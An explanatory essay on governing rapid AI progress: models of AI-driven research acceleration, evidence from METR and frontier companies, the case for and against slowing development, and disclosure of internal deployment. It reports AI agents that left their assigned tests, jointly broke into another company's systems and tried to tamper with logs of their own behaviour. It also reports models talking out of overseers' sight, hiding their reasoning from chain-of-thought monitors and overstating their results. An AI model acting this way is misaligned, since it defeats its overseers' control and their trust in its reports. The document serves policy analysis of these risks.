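# Governance proposals for governments and AI developers during rapid AI progress

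## Why rapid AI progress strains ordinary policymaking

Governance proposals for rapid AI progress are plans for what governments and AI companies should do if AI capabilities rise faster than laws, safety research and public institutions can adapt. They mainly concern frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that build AI models among the most capable of their time. Some proposals would let outsiders see what happens inside these companies. Others would slow or stop development under stated conditions, give governments the legal power to do so, or commit rival countries to the same limits. Some people in the debate want to continue development and adapt along the way, while others want to stop developing more capable systems altogether, and many hold positions in between.

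The underlying concern dates from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, as Ord (2026) recounts in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. In 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments. By September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had argued for slower progress in an essay, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

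Ordinary policymaking takes time, and much of its quality comes from that time. Legislators gather evidence and consult, agencies write detailed rules, and experience exposes mistakes that are then corrected. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes a thought experiment in which the events of 1925 to 2025 happen in ten years, but these processes don't speed up. The Cuban Missile Crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to reply to the Soviet ultimatum. The paper also notes that in 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results were announced, possibly because the law required at least 15 days' public notice. A month is quick for government, but whether it is quick enough for AI depends on how models improve and how much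 of that improvement AI itself can supply.

### How developers make a frontier model

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values. Developers set those values in stages. In pretraining, they run a large body of text through the network, which predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) at each point in the text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the values to reduce the errors. The error that remains at the end is the pretraining loss.

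Post-training comes next, and its most important part here is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever produced the successful attempts. This works well for coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives choosing a new research direction as an example. This difference explains much of the uneven record described below.

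Every stage uses compute, the hardware and processing time used to train, test and run models. Running a trained model to do work is called inference. A developer must divide its compute among training, experiments and inference, and the more it uses for inference, the more copies of a model it can run at once.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated how fast AI was improving as of early 2025. The compute used in notable frontier training runs had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year. Together these raised "effective" training compute more than tenfold a year. Anthropic informally estimated that post-training improvements contributed a further factor of three. Only the growth in compute came from new chips, while the other gains came from software, which a company can change without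 building anything an outsider would notice.

### The feedback loop

Automated AI research means using AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes where this might lead. Its authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

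Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which better AI systems enlarge the research workforce, because a company can run many copies of them, and the larger workforce builds better systems. They focus on software because the loop can run quickly there. A company can use an improved model in its own laboratories almost at once, while new chips depend on factories and data centres that take years to build.

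The AI research workforce could be very large. By one estimate, OpenAI alone has enough inference compute to generate about ten trillion tokens a day, and a model produces about half a million tokens on a research task lasting up to eight hours. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, though the figure could be ten times too high or too low. The estimate assumes that AI systems are as good as expert researchers and cost no more to run than present models. It does not address whether 20 million researchers could find enough worthwhile work.

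Economists have a way to frame that problem. Discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, but in this case each discovery also enlarges the workforce looking for the next. The "returns to research effort", written *r*, express which effect wins once AI does all the research. Chan and colleagues let *A* stand for the quality of AI software and *E* for the amount of research labour, and adapt an equation from the economics of innovation:

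$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

The left side is the speed at which software improves. The higher β is, the faster new ideas become harder to find. A higher λ means that extra researchers add more progress; λ falls when they duplicate one another's work. Under full automation, AI supplies all the research labour, so *E* rises in proportion to *A*. Substituting that into the equation makes the growth rate of *A* proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. Growth therefore speeds up only if λ exceeds β, which means that *r*, or λ divided by β, is above 1.

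- If *r* is below 1, diminishing returns dominate. Each doubling of software quality takes longer than the one before, and progress fades.
- If *r* equals 1, the two effects cancel and progress continues at a constant rate.
- If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Progress accelerates for as long as the condition holds, which cannot be forever, since computation has physical limits.

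Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* from the history of three subfields of AI research and obtained central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues use the averages across the subfields, a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which imply that each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly how often software improvements have been doubling the efficiency of training. Nine doublings would then take about 17 months, after which AI would make a year's worth of progress at today's pace in about five weeks.

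This is too uncertain to be read as a forecast. The 90% intervals around the three estimates are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three allow for progress that fades. Compute also grew fast during the years the data cover, so some of the gains that Ho and Whitfill attribute to software may have depended on bigger machines, in which case the true *r* is lower. On the other hand, most estimates ignore post-training, which tends to make them too low. Economists have tested equations of this kind on growth of a few per cent a year, far slower than the rates at issue here.

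Chan and colleagues consider four frictions, but their calculation includes only diminishing returns. One of the three it omits is a shortage of compute or data. Researchers test ideas by running experiments, and if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, limited evidence suggests that software alone cannot produce an explosion. It is unclear whether they have to grow this way. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale, but developers already extrapolate from very small ones and might learn to do it better. Internet text is also on course to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. Models can generate their own practice material in mathematics and programming, but in biology they may have to wait for laboratory results.

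Tasks that resist automation could also hold up AI progress. The evidence on this is theoretical. In one model of combined software and hardware research, fast enough automation could in principle overcome such bottlenecks, but no one has good data on which tasks would remain. The remaining constraint is time, since a frontier training run can take three months or more regardless of the researchers' skill. Developers can shorten the cycle by repeatedly improving an existing model after pretraining.

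Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, makes this last point mathematically. He defines the generation time as the time one trip around the loop takes, and shows that growth cannot approach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. Models like the one above can therefore make the most extreme outcome look easier to reach than it is. Ord also identifies growth that outruns any exponential without reaching such a point, so his result offers limited reassurance to a legislature. A tenfold increase in pace would overwhelm most procedures for making law, even if growth later slowed.

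### How fast progress was in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, produces the best-known measure of the pace of AI progress. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then find the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, which they call the model's time horizon. Time horizons stood at about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) estimates time horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on a new and harder set of tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. It is not unusual for a bill to take two years to become a working law. If horizons kept doubling at that rate for two years, they would grow about a hundredfold.

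The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the completion times as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

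A horizon of 27 hours does not mean that a model can take over three days of somebody's job. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that at a success rate of 80%, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observes in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Some gap was to be expected, because Naam is comparing tidy test problems with messy assignments. His finding that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict is stronger evidence. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*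 finds that capabilities have sped up on three of four measures, but those three lean heavily towards programming and mathematics.

The more direct evidence for governance comes from inside the companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced that the company had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. For every human workday, its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays, where an agent is an AI system that pursues a task through many steps with some independence. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. However, its people still chose the priorities, and more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention.

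OpenAI's November sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely across tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, contrasts the agents' success at monitoring training runs with a 75% failure rate on complex inference code.

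Anthropic has reported steeper changes. According to company figures collected by Chan and colleagues, AI's share of Anthropic's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In March 2026, AI did 1% of the company's research and development work with people supervising only at a high level, and by August it did 26%. Neither figure measures progress itself, since a company can write far more code without its models improving proportionally.

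A small METR team tried to measure AI progress itself, spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and that the team tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The team saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year. But the estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Readers cannot settle the matter themselves because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

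If the doubling is real, it implies a much larger change in how researchers work. Cotra, a METR employee who did not take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Capabilities grow through both compute and software, so if compute growth is unchanged, software must advance perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall rate. Software progress depends on labour and experiments. If the two matter about equally and only labour speeds up, labour must increase by roughly the square of the increase in software progress, or four to nine times. After allowing for ideas having become harder to find, Cotra estimates that the increase in labour is about tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold, though such self-reports are weak evidence.

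In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes the result as strong evidence that AI research will be fully automated sooner than he had thought. He has changed his view only moderately on whether progress would then keep accelerating. A doubling achieved mostly through labour shows that compute does not already block such gains, but compute could still become the bottleneck later.

An October 2026 result from Epoch AI points the other way. Its InnovationEval test measures whether a model can invent a machine-learning technique as good as one that people recently published and the model has never seen. The human technique used for comparison was a training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the models' best efforts achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after experiments that used thousands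 of dollars' worth of computing time. The models' own write-ups overstated their results. These are early results from a single comparison, but an automated researcher would have to do this kind of work.

The two bodies of evidence are compatible. Building a frontier model takes both engineering and research, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains, and a company can speed up greatly by handing code, debugging and the supervision of training runs to AI while people continue to supply the ideas. That seems to be the situation in late 2026. The evidence for a large acceleration in engineering is good, but a self-sustaining loop remains unproven. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains have not reached the threshold for an explosion, though they think newer systems are probably getting close.

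### Why waiting for proof is difficult

Legislatures normally respond to a disputed danger by waiting for better evidence. With AI, that evidence may arrive just as progress accelerates, and in places officials cannot see. Companies use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and current reporting laws either cover such use poorly or do not specify what to report. Defences can also lag behind threats for non-political reasons. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a vaccine still needs factories and clinics, while a virus spreads by itself. They conclude that governments have to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in.

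Automating AI research may also weaken human oversight, because people who do less of the research have fewer chances to notice problems. In the summer of 2026, roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had assigned to take cybersecurity tests separately went outside their task and together broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also tried to tamper with the records of their own behaviour.

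In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons to slow down, this incident and the acceleration of AI research. He accepts that the economic damage was minimal, but worries that a similar group of agents with six to twelve months' more capability could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of harm. That is a conjecture about future systems, but the incident is on record, and OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. No public authority had a procedure ready for such a case, and the company chose the measure, its scope and its length. Replacing such improvisation with a standing rule requires settling five questions.

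1. What triggers the restriction? It could be a date, an incident, a test result or a measured pace. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 for Anthropic shows how awkward the last of these is, because a rule that took effect at a doubling of pace might be long overdue or nowhere near.
2. What does it limit? When OpenAI put its Astra model under tighter security in August 2026, the computing power going to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but other models took up about 85% of what it had released. A limit on one activity can move the work elsewhere.
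3. Who decides? The same facts can support different readings. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, yet considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Giving the decision to a government has dangers too, and Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed power could let officials slow every company except a favourite.
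4. How can others check compliance? Most of the relevant facts sit inside companies that have commercial reasons to keep them secret, and a rival country will have reasons of its own.
5. What ends it? The end could come on a fixed date, after a successful safety test or by someone's decision. If nobody specifies this at the start, the developers will press for an early end and their critics for none, with no agreed standard for choosing between them.

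## Arguments for and against slowing AI development

Proposals to slow AI development vary in how much they would restrict and for how long. Pacing lets development continue but limits how fast the most advanced models become more capable. A pause temporarily stops increases in capability, and a prohibition stops them with no date for resuming. When Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, he wanted companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators confirming that they had done so. He specified that he did not mean halting training or technical progress.

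In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) call for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better algorithms. They aim to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in almost every field. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

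The case for any of these measures rests on four premises:

1. AI capabilities may outrun people's ability to understand and control them.
2. People would use the extra time well.
3. The slowdown would hold, and would not simply move development into less careful hands.
4. The benefits lost to delay are worth less than the reduction in risk.

A slowdown of one year needs much weaker versions of these premises than a ban lasting decades.

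### Capability and control

*An Alien Mind*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), makes the most detailed argument from inside a frontier company that control is falling behind. It describes alignment as a problem of generalisation, because developers teach a model how to behave during training and the model then encounters situations that training did not cover. In one common method, another AI system grades the model's behaviour against written principles. This works well on average but depends on which situations the training includes. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents respected a boundary against deceiving people to gain access, yet took other actions that were plainly out of bounds. Another method draws on examples of good conduct in the pretraining data. Enough later training on very hard goals can undermine it, because the model learns to bend well-meaning reasoning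 towards whatever achieves the goal.

Since neither method is dependable, OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring, mainly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working towards an answer. The company tries not to train on this text, so that the model has no incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki reports that the technique is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers often have to supervise during training. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing anything down. He concludes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer".

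Monitoring has also failed in a simpler way. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI trained models for months while they had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and discovered this access only after the attack on Hugging Face. The models exchanged hundreds of thousands of messages, according to *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, Fist and Khan's analysis from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank.

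Pachocki's essay also contains evidence against slowing down. He describes GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, as significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Alignment is therefore improving, though it is unclear whether it will keep up with capability. His strong expectation that AI will increasingly drive its own development is based on internal results that outsiders cannot check.

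Fist and Khan are more cautious, finding the risks of automated AI research plausible but hard to evaluate on present evidence. They also raise a different control problem, which is the public's control over AI companies. Companies use new models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. If progress sped up, that delay would put a company's internal models much further ahead of what everyone else has, which could give one firm a large advantage in hacking or persuasion.

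The evidence supports a modest version of the premise. A leading company lost track of what its systems were doing, and the damage happened to be small. This does not show that a catastrophe is likely, and estimates of the risk vary enormously.

### What extra time would buy

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, but no such pause followed.

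Amodei thinks slowing AI development in 2023 "made little sense", because nobody had a good answer for how to use the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception or hacking. Slowing down to study their alignment risks, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models, however, display the problems that researchers want to understand. He believes that if developers spent an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

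This argument is good for laboratory research but weaker for institutions. Governments could have used 2023 to write reporting rules or train inspectors without a dangerous model to study, and the letter called for work on governance as well as safety. Amodei's reasoning could also justify putting off a slowdown indefinitely, since next year's models will always be more informative than this year's.

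Bostrom argues that a pause would improve safety more if it began when researchers first had the system they need to make safe than if a pause of the same length came years earlier or later. He expects safety research to advance at a moderate pace until then, very rapidly for the next few weeks or months as researchers study the system directly and use it to help with the work, and fairly fast for about another year. After that, he expects the easier problems to run out. These stages are assumptions that nobody has measured.

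How much safety research a one-year slowdown would allow also depends on whether people or AI systems do the work. Fist and Khan describe a project in which Anthropic gave its models an open problem in AI safety and let them propose and test hypotheses. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar five to seven days. If models did as well on other problems, a slowdown in which they did much of the safety work could achieve far more than human researchers would in the same time. However, the project covered a single problem with a measurable score, and models do best on problems of that kind.

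A complete stop might waste some of the time gained, because, as Pachocki points out, progress on alignment has usually been intertwined with progress on capability. For example, developers could read a model's chain of thought only once they had built models that reason in writing. He would therefore direct automated research towards alignment and slow down as needed. Fist and Khan would restrict only the riskiest parts of automated AI research and encourage companies to move the staff and compute to safety work and to spreading existing AI through the economy. Yudkowsky and Soares see little hope in research on current systems. They would use the time to develop people with genetically enhanced intelligence who could guide the transition. This is one reason their delay would have to be so long.

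### Whether a slowdown would hold

A company that is ahead of its competitors can slow down on its own. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a rival catches up. The pause would be short, since any lead amounted to a few months when he wrote, and it was unclear which company led.

National regulation could hold every company in one country to the same limit. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but is writing in a personal capacity, is fairly hopeful about it. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* compares such regulation to certifying aircraft. Each developer would submit a safety case to a regulator, which could approve or refuse the next step without building any AI itself. The companies would continue to compete.

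In January 2026, Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would continue if democratic ones held back, and he saw no way to persuade them not to. Eight months later, he proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on limits among themselves and that their governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". He explained why extra time has become more useful, but this does not resolve his earlier objection that authoritarian countries would continue.

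Carlsmith thinks people often overstate this objection by treating AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In his two-country example, the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If your rival is racing, you have a reason to race too, because winning lowers the risk from 60% to 50% and leaves you in charge if things go well. If your rival holds back, racing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, which few benefits could justify. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Both sides will cooperate if each expects the other to, so a government can cause a race by announcing that its rival is bound to cheat.

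The numbers are invented, and the argument works only if both governments believe something like them. Carlsmith acknowledges that a leader who thinks the danger is imaginary will race anyway.

Even a sincere agreement would weaken over time, because algorithms keep improving and research on them is hard to detect. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a rogue project with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A pause would probably slow algorithmic research by reducing the compute available for experiments, but automated research could speed it up. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could hold back dangerous AI for at least a few years and perhaps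 longer, but that pauses lasting decades face a serious and possibly fatal obstacle.

The political obstacle to slowing AI development may be easier to overcome than it looks. Yudkowsky and Soares point to the Second World War, when the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's dollars. The war showed that governments can make efforts on the required scale, though nobody disputed that the Allies' enemy existed, and people do dispute the danger from AI.

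A slowdown could also do harm even if everyone complied with it. Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, might backfire. If chips and algorithms kept improving while companies trained no larger models, lifting the pause could release several years of progress at once. A pause with an exemption for national security could move development into military programmes, which have less public oversight. A pause that came too early might look pointless and make people less willing to accept another. Carlsmith worries most about the concentration of power. A national regulator can be independent of the companies it oversees, but rival states have no equivalent authority above them. Whoever enforced a global limit might also end up controlling the most powerful AI.

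### What delay would cost

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. Bostrom argues against long delays because of deaths like this. About 170,000 people die every day, so he considers it unsafe to wait in a world without superintelligence. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who will eventually die without a dangerous operation, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

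His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

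$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

This holds for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on radical life extension. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the threshold would fall to 33%.

The more useful question is how long to wait while safety improves. Let $p_0$ be the initial risk of catastrophe, *s* the rate at which safety work reduces it, $m_0$ the annual death rate before superintelligence and $m_1$ the rate afterwards. Bostrom takes the death rates to be 1/40 and 1/1400. The delay that maximises life expectancy is then

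$$t^{*}=\frac{1}{s}\ln\left(\frac{p_0(m_0+s)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

The idea is to wait as long as another year removes more risk from AI than it adds in ordinary deaths. If the expression inside the logarithm is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.

If the initial risk is 50% and safety work cuts it by 20% a year, the optimal wait under the formula is about seven years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 10%. If safety work cuts the risk by 90% a year, the optimal wait is under two years, because little risk remains after that. At 1% a year, it is best to launch at once, because waiting reduces the risk too little. Long delays make sense only between these extremes. Bostrom adds several refinements, including people's reluctance to gamble the years they have for a chance of many more. Most of them change the length of the delay but not this pattern. Giving extra weight to the worst off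 usually shortens the delay, because the sick and the old have the least time to wait.

Carlsmith accepts that delay does harm but thinks it does less than Bostrom estimates. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%, whereas Bostrom's simplified death rate is 2.5%. With the lower rate, the formula gives a wait of nearly thirteen years instead of seven. That somewhat overstates the difference, because people alive now would die at a rising rate as they aged.

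Bostrom's models also count only people who already exist. In a reply to readers of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he writes that he would not argue that this stance is correct or that it is the one he endorses overall. His 2003 work found that, if future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce the risk of extinction. Carlsmith counts future generations, and compares the risk from AI with the risk that something else destroys civilisation during the delay, roughly 0.1% a year by his estimate. Using both background rates, he estimates that waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks safety research could easily achieve that for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

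However, counting future people does not justify waiting for certainty about safety. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. Carlsmith criticises campaigners who would demand something like a formal proof of safety before development resumed.

Delay could make the world less safe as well as slow medical progress. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that the world will need them for defence, to secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents. He does not think this justifies racing regardless of the consequences. Less capable AI might help with defence in the meantime, and if it also reduced deaths from ordinary causes, the case for waiting would be stronger.

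The argument that delay is harmful is therefore effective against a ban lasting decades, but much less so against pacing. Bostrom advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards the critical capability and then being ready to slow down before scaling it up and deploying it widely. In many of his models, the best choice is a pause of months or a few years at that stage. Amodei also wants a year or two of delay, and he thinks AI began advancing drastically faster in about the summer of 2026. The two arguments differ largely over whether AI has already reached the critical capability.

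### Where the main positions part

President Donald Trump rejected the call to slow down on 13 September 2026, a day after Amodei made it. He told reporters that the United States led China and that "whoever wins with AI wins", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. He said guardrails were possible but that people were "bringing up things that won't happen". Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump's allies also call the companies' concerns overblown or self-serving.

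The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose slowing for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, because organisations take a long time to adopt any general-purpose technology. They would use that time to make society more resilient to accidents and misuse. They think that restricting AI to a few trusted developers would concentrate power and leave society more fragile. Their argument about adoption is strong for hospitals and law firms, but less reassuring for AI research, where developers can adopt their own systems without waiting for other organisations.

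Support for pacing AI development spread quickly among AI companies. More than 1,300 employees of US frontier developers signed an open letter, first published in July 2026, asking the government to help develop ways to pace automated AI research. On 12 September, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would match Anthropic's commitment to admit outside evaluators.

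These companies think a limited slowdown would help and that coordination could sustain it, but so far they have continued to compete. Pachocki says OpenAI is directing its research towards AI that improves itself because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. In the same essay, he says that greatly accelerating such research is not the right thing for the field to do collectively. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until regulators or auditors can enforce shared safety standards.

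Fist and Khan would prepare for pacing but not impose it yet. They fear that if serious risks appeared and no plan existed, public pressure would lead to a crude measure, such as a recently proposed ban on AI data centres. Such a ban would stop useful computing as well as dangerous computing.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose *AI 2027* scenario Vice President JD Vance has read, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). The proposal would also require companies to be more transparent and spread power over AI across more firms and countries. According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, one purpose of slowing down is to postpone the point at which AI systems could sabotage AI research and align the next model to themselves. An agreement to delay until 2040 would be much harder to keep than one for Amodei's year or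 two, since it would have to last through several changes of government.

MIRI's position follows from Yudkowsky and Soares's belief that disaster is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. On that view, an extra year of alignment research removes very little risk, and no medical benefit can compensate because nobody would live to receive it. The argument's weak point is this near-certainty. Someone who puts the risk at 20% and expects research to reduce it steadily has reason to slow down, but not to give up research on these systems.

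### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when rules come to serve the companies they govern instead of the public. *Anthropic Armageddon*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, accuses Amodei of regulatory capture. It compares AI companies that help design safety rules to drug makers that design an approval process so costly that generic competitors cannot enter the market. The piece criticizes, among other things, Amodei's proposals in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. It says he would let the federal government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests and would restrict open-source AI, which others can download and modify.

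Critics can also object to the September plan, in which Amodei asked the US government for a waiver from antitrust law so that competitors could coordinate on safety. Antitrust law is normally meant to prevent companies from agreeing to release better products more slowly, whatever their reasons.

Amodei says that Anthropic has argued for regulation even when this brought accusations of hype and regulatory capture. According to an analysis in Lawfare, he has also repeatedly asked for lighter rules for smaller companies that do not work at the frontier. Such an exemption partly answers the accusation of regulatory capture, because start-ups building on existing models would avoid the compliance costs, though a start-up trying to overtake Anthropic would still face them.

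Pacing also affects competition differently from an expensive approval process. A limit that applies only to the leading developers hurts them because rivals can catch up, while one that applies to everyone who reaches the same level can preserve the current ranking. The details of the rule therefore matter more than its supporters' sincerity. A self-interested company may still be right about the danger, but its interest is a reason to let someone else set the thresholds and check the evidence.

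## What outsiders need to see inside AI companies

Setting thresholds for a slowdown requires evidence, and AI companies hold most of it. The most important evidence concerns internal deployment, because an acceleration of AI research would start there. Internal deployment is a company's use of a model in its own work, often before or without releasing it publicly.

### Why rules tied to release miss internal use

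Product regulation usually takes effect when something goes on sale. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) examined American and European rules for frontier AI enacted or proposed in 2025, and found that this approach leaves internal use poorly covered. Officials can learn about a public model from users, independent researchers, journalists and competitors, even if the developer tells them nothing, but they have no such sources for internal use.

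The internal version of a model can also be riskier than the public one. Companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. A company may also let an internal system edit its code, start training runs and direct other AI systems, which it would not let a customer's chatbot do.

Internal deployment may not have a clear date, because a system can gradually go from being an experiment to something the company relies on while engineers keep changing it. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January, then trains further and connects to new tools every day through February. By March its capabilities may be substantially different, even though no single change was big enough to require a new assessment under the company's own criteria.

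Extending the rules to internal use requires regulators to distinguish use from research, but a model that helps build its successor is involved in both. Regulators could classify systems by function, based on whether the company relies on the system's work, whether it can reach sensitive infrastructure and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. These are the right criteria, but regulators would depend on the company for the information. Obligations could instead start once a model has used a set amount of inference compute, which is easier to check but would cover some harmless work and miss some dangerous work. A regulator could combine the two approaches, using compute to decide which systems a company must report and the functional criteria to decide what the report contains.

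### What companies could report

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 indicators of how far AI has taken over AI research and what follows from it. Several concern the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Oversight here means both understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. The main indicators are these:

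| Indicator | How a company would measure it | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research done by AI | Staff surveys, records of how researchers spend their time, and numbers of researchers | Which tasks AI has taken over, and whether people still spend time checking its work |
| Spending on people and compute | Compute costs as a percentage of all research spending | Whether AI is replacing human labour |
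| Use of compute | Division among research activities, including internal inference | Whether the company is running a larger AI workforce |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed test score | Whether software progress is speeding up |
| Oversight procedures | Lists of what AI may do without human approval, AI's part in major decisions, and defects found at each level of review | Whether human control is shrinking or failing |
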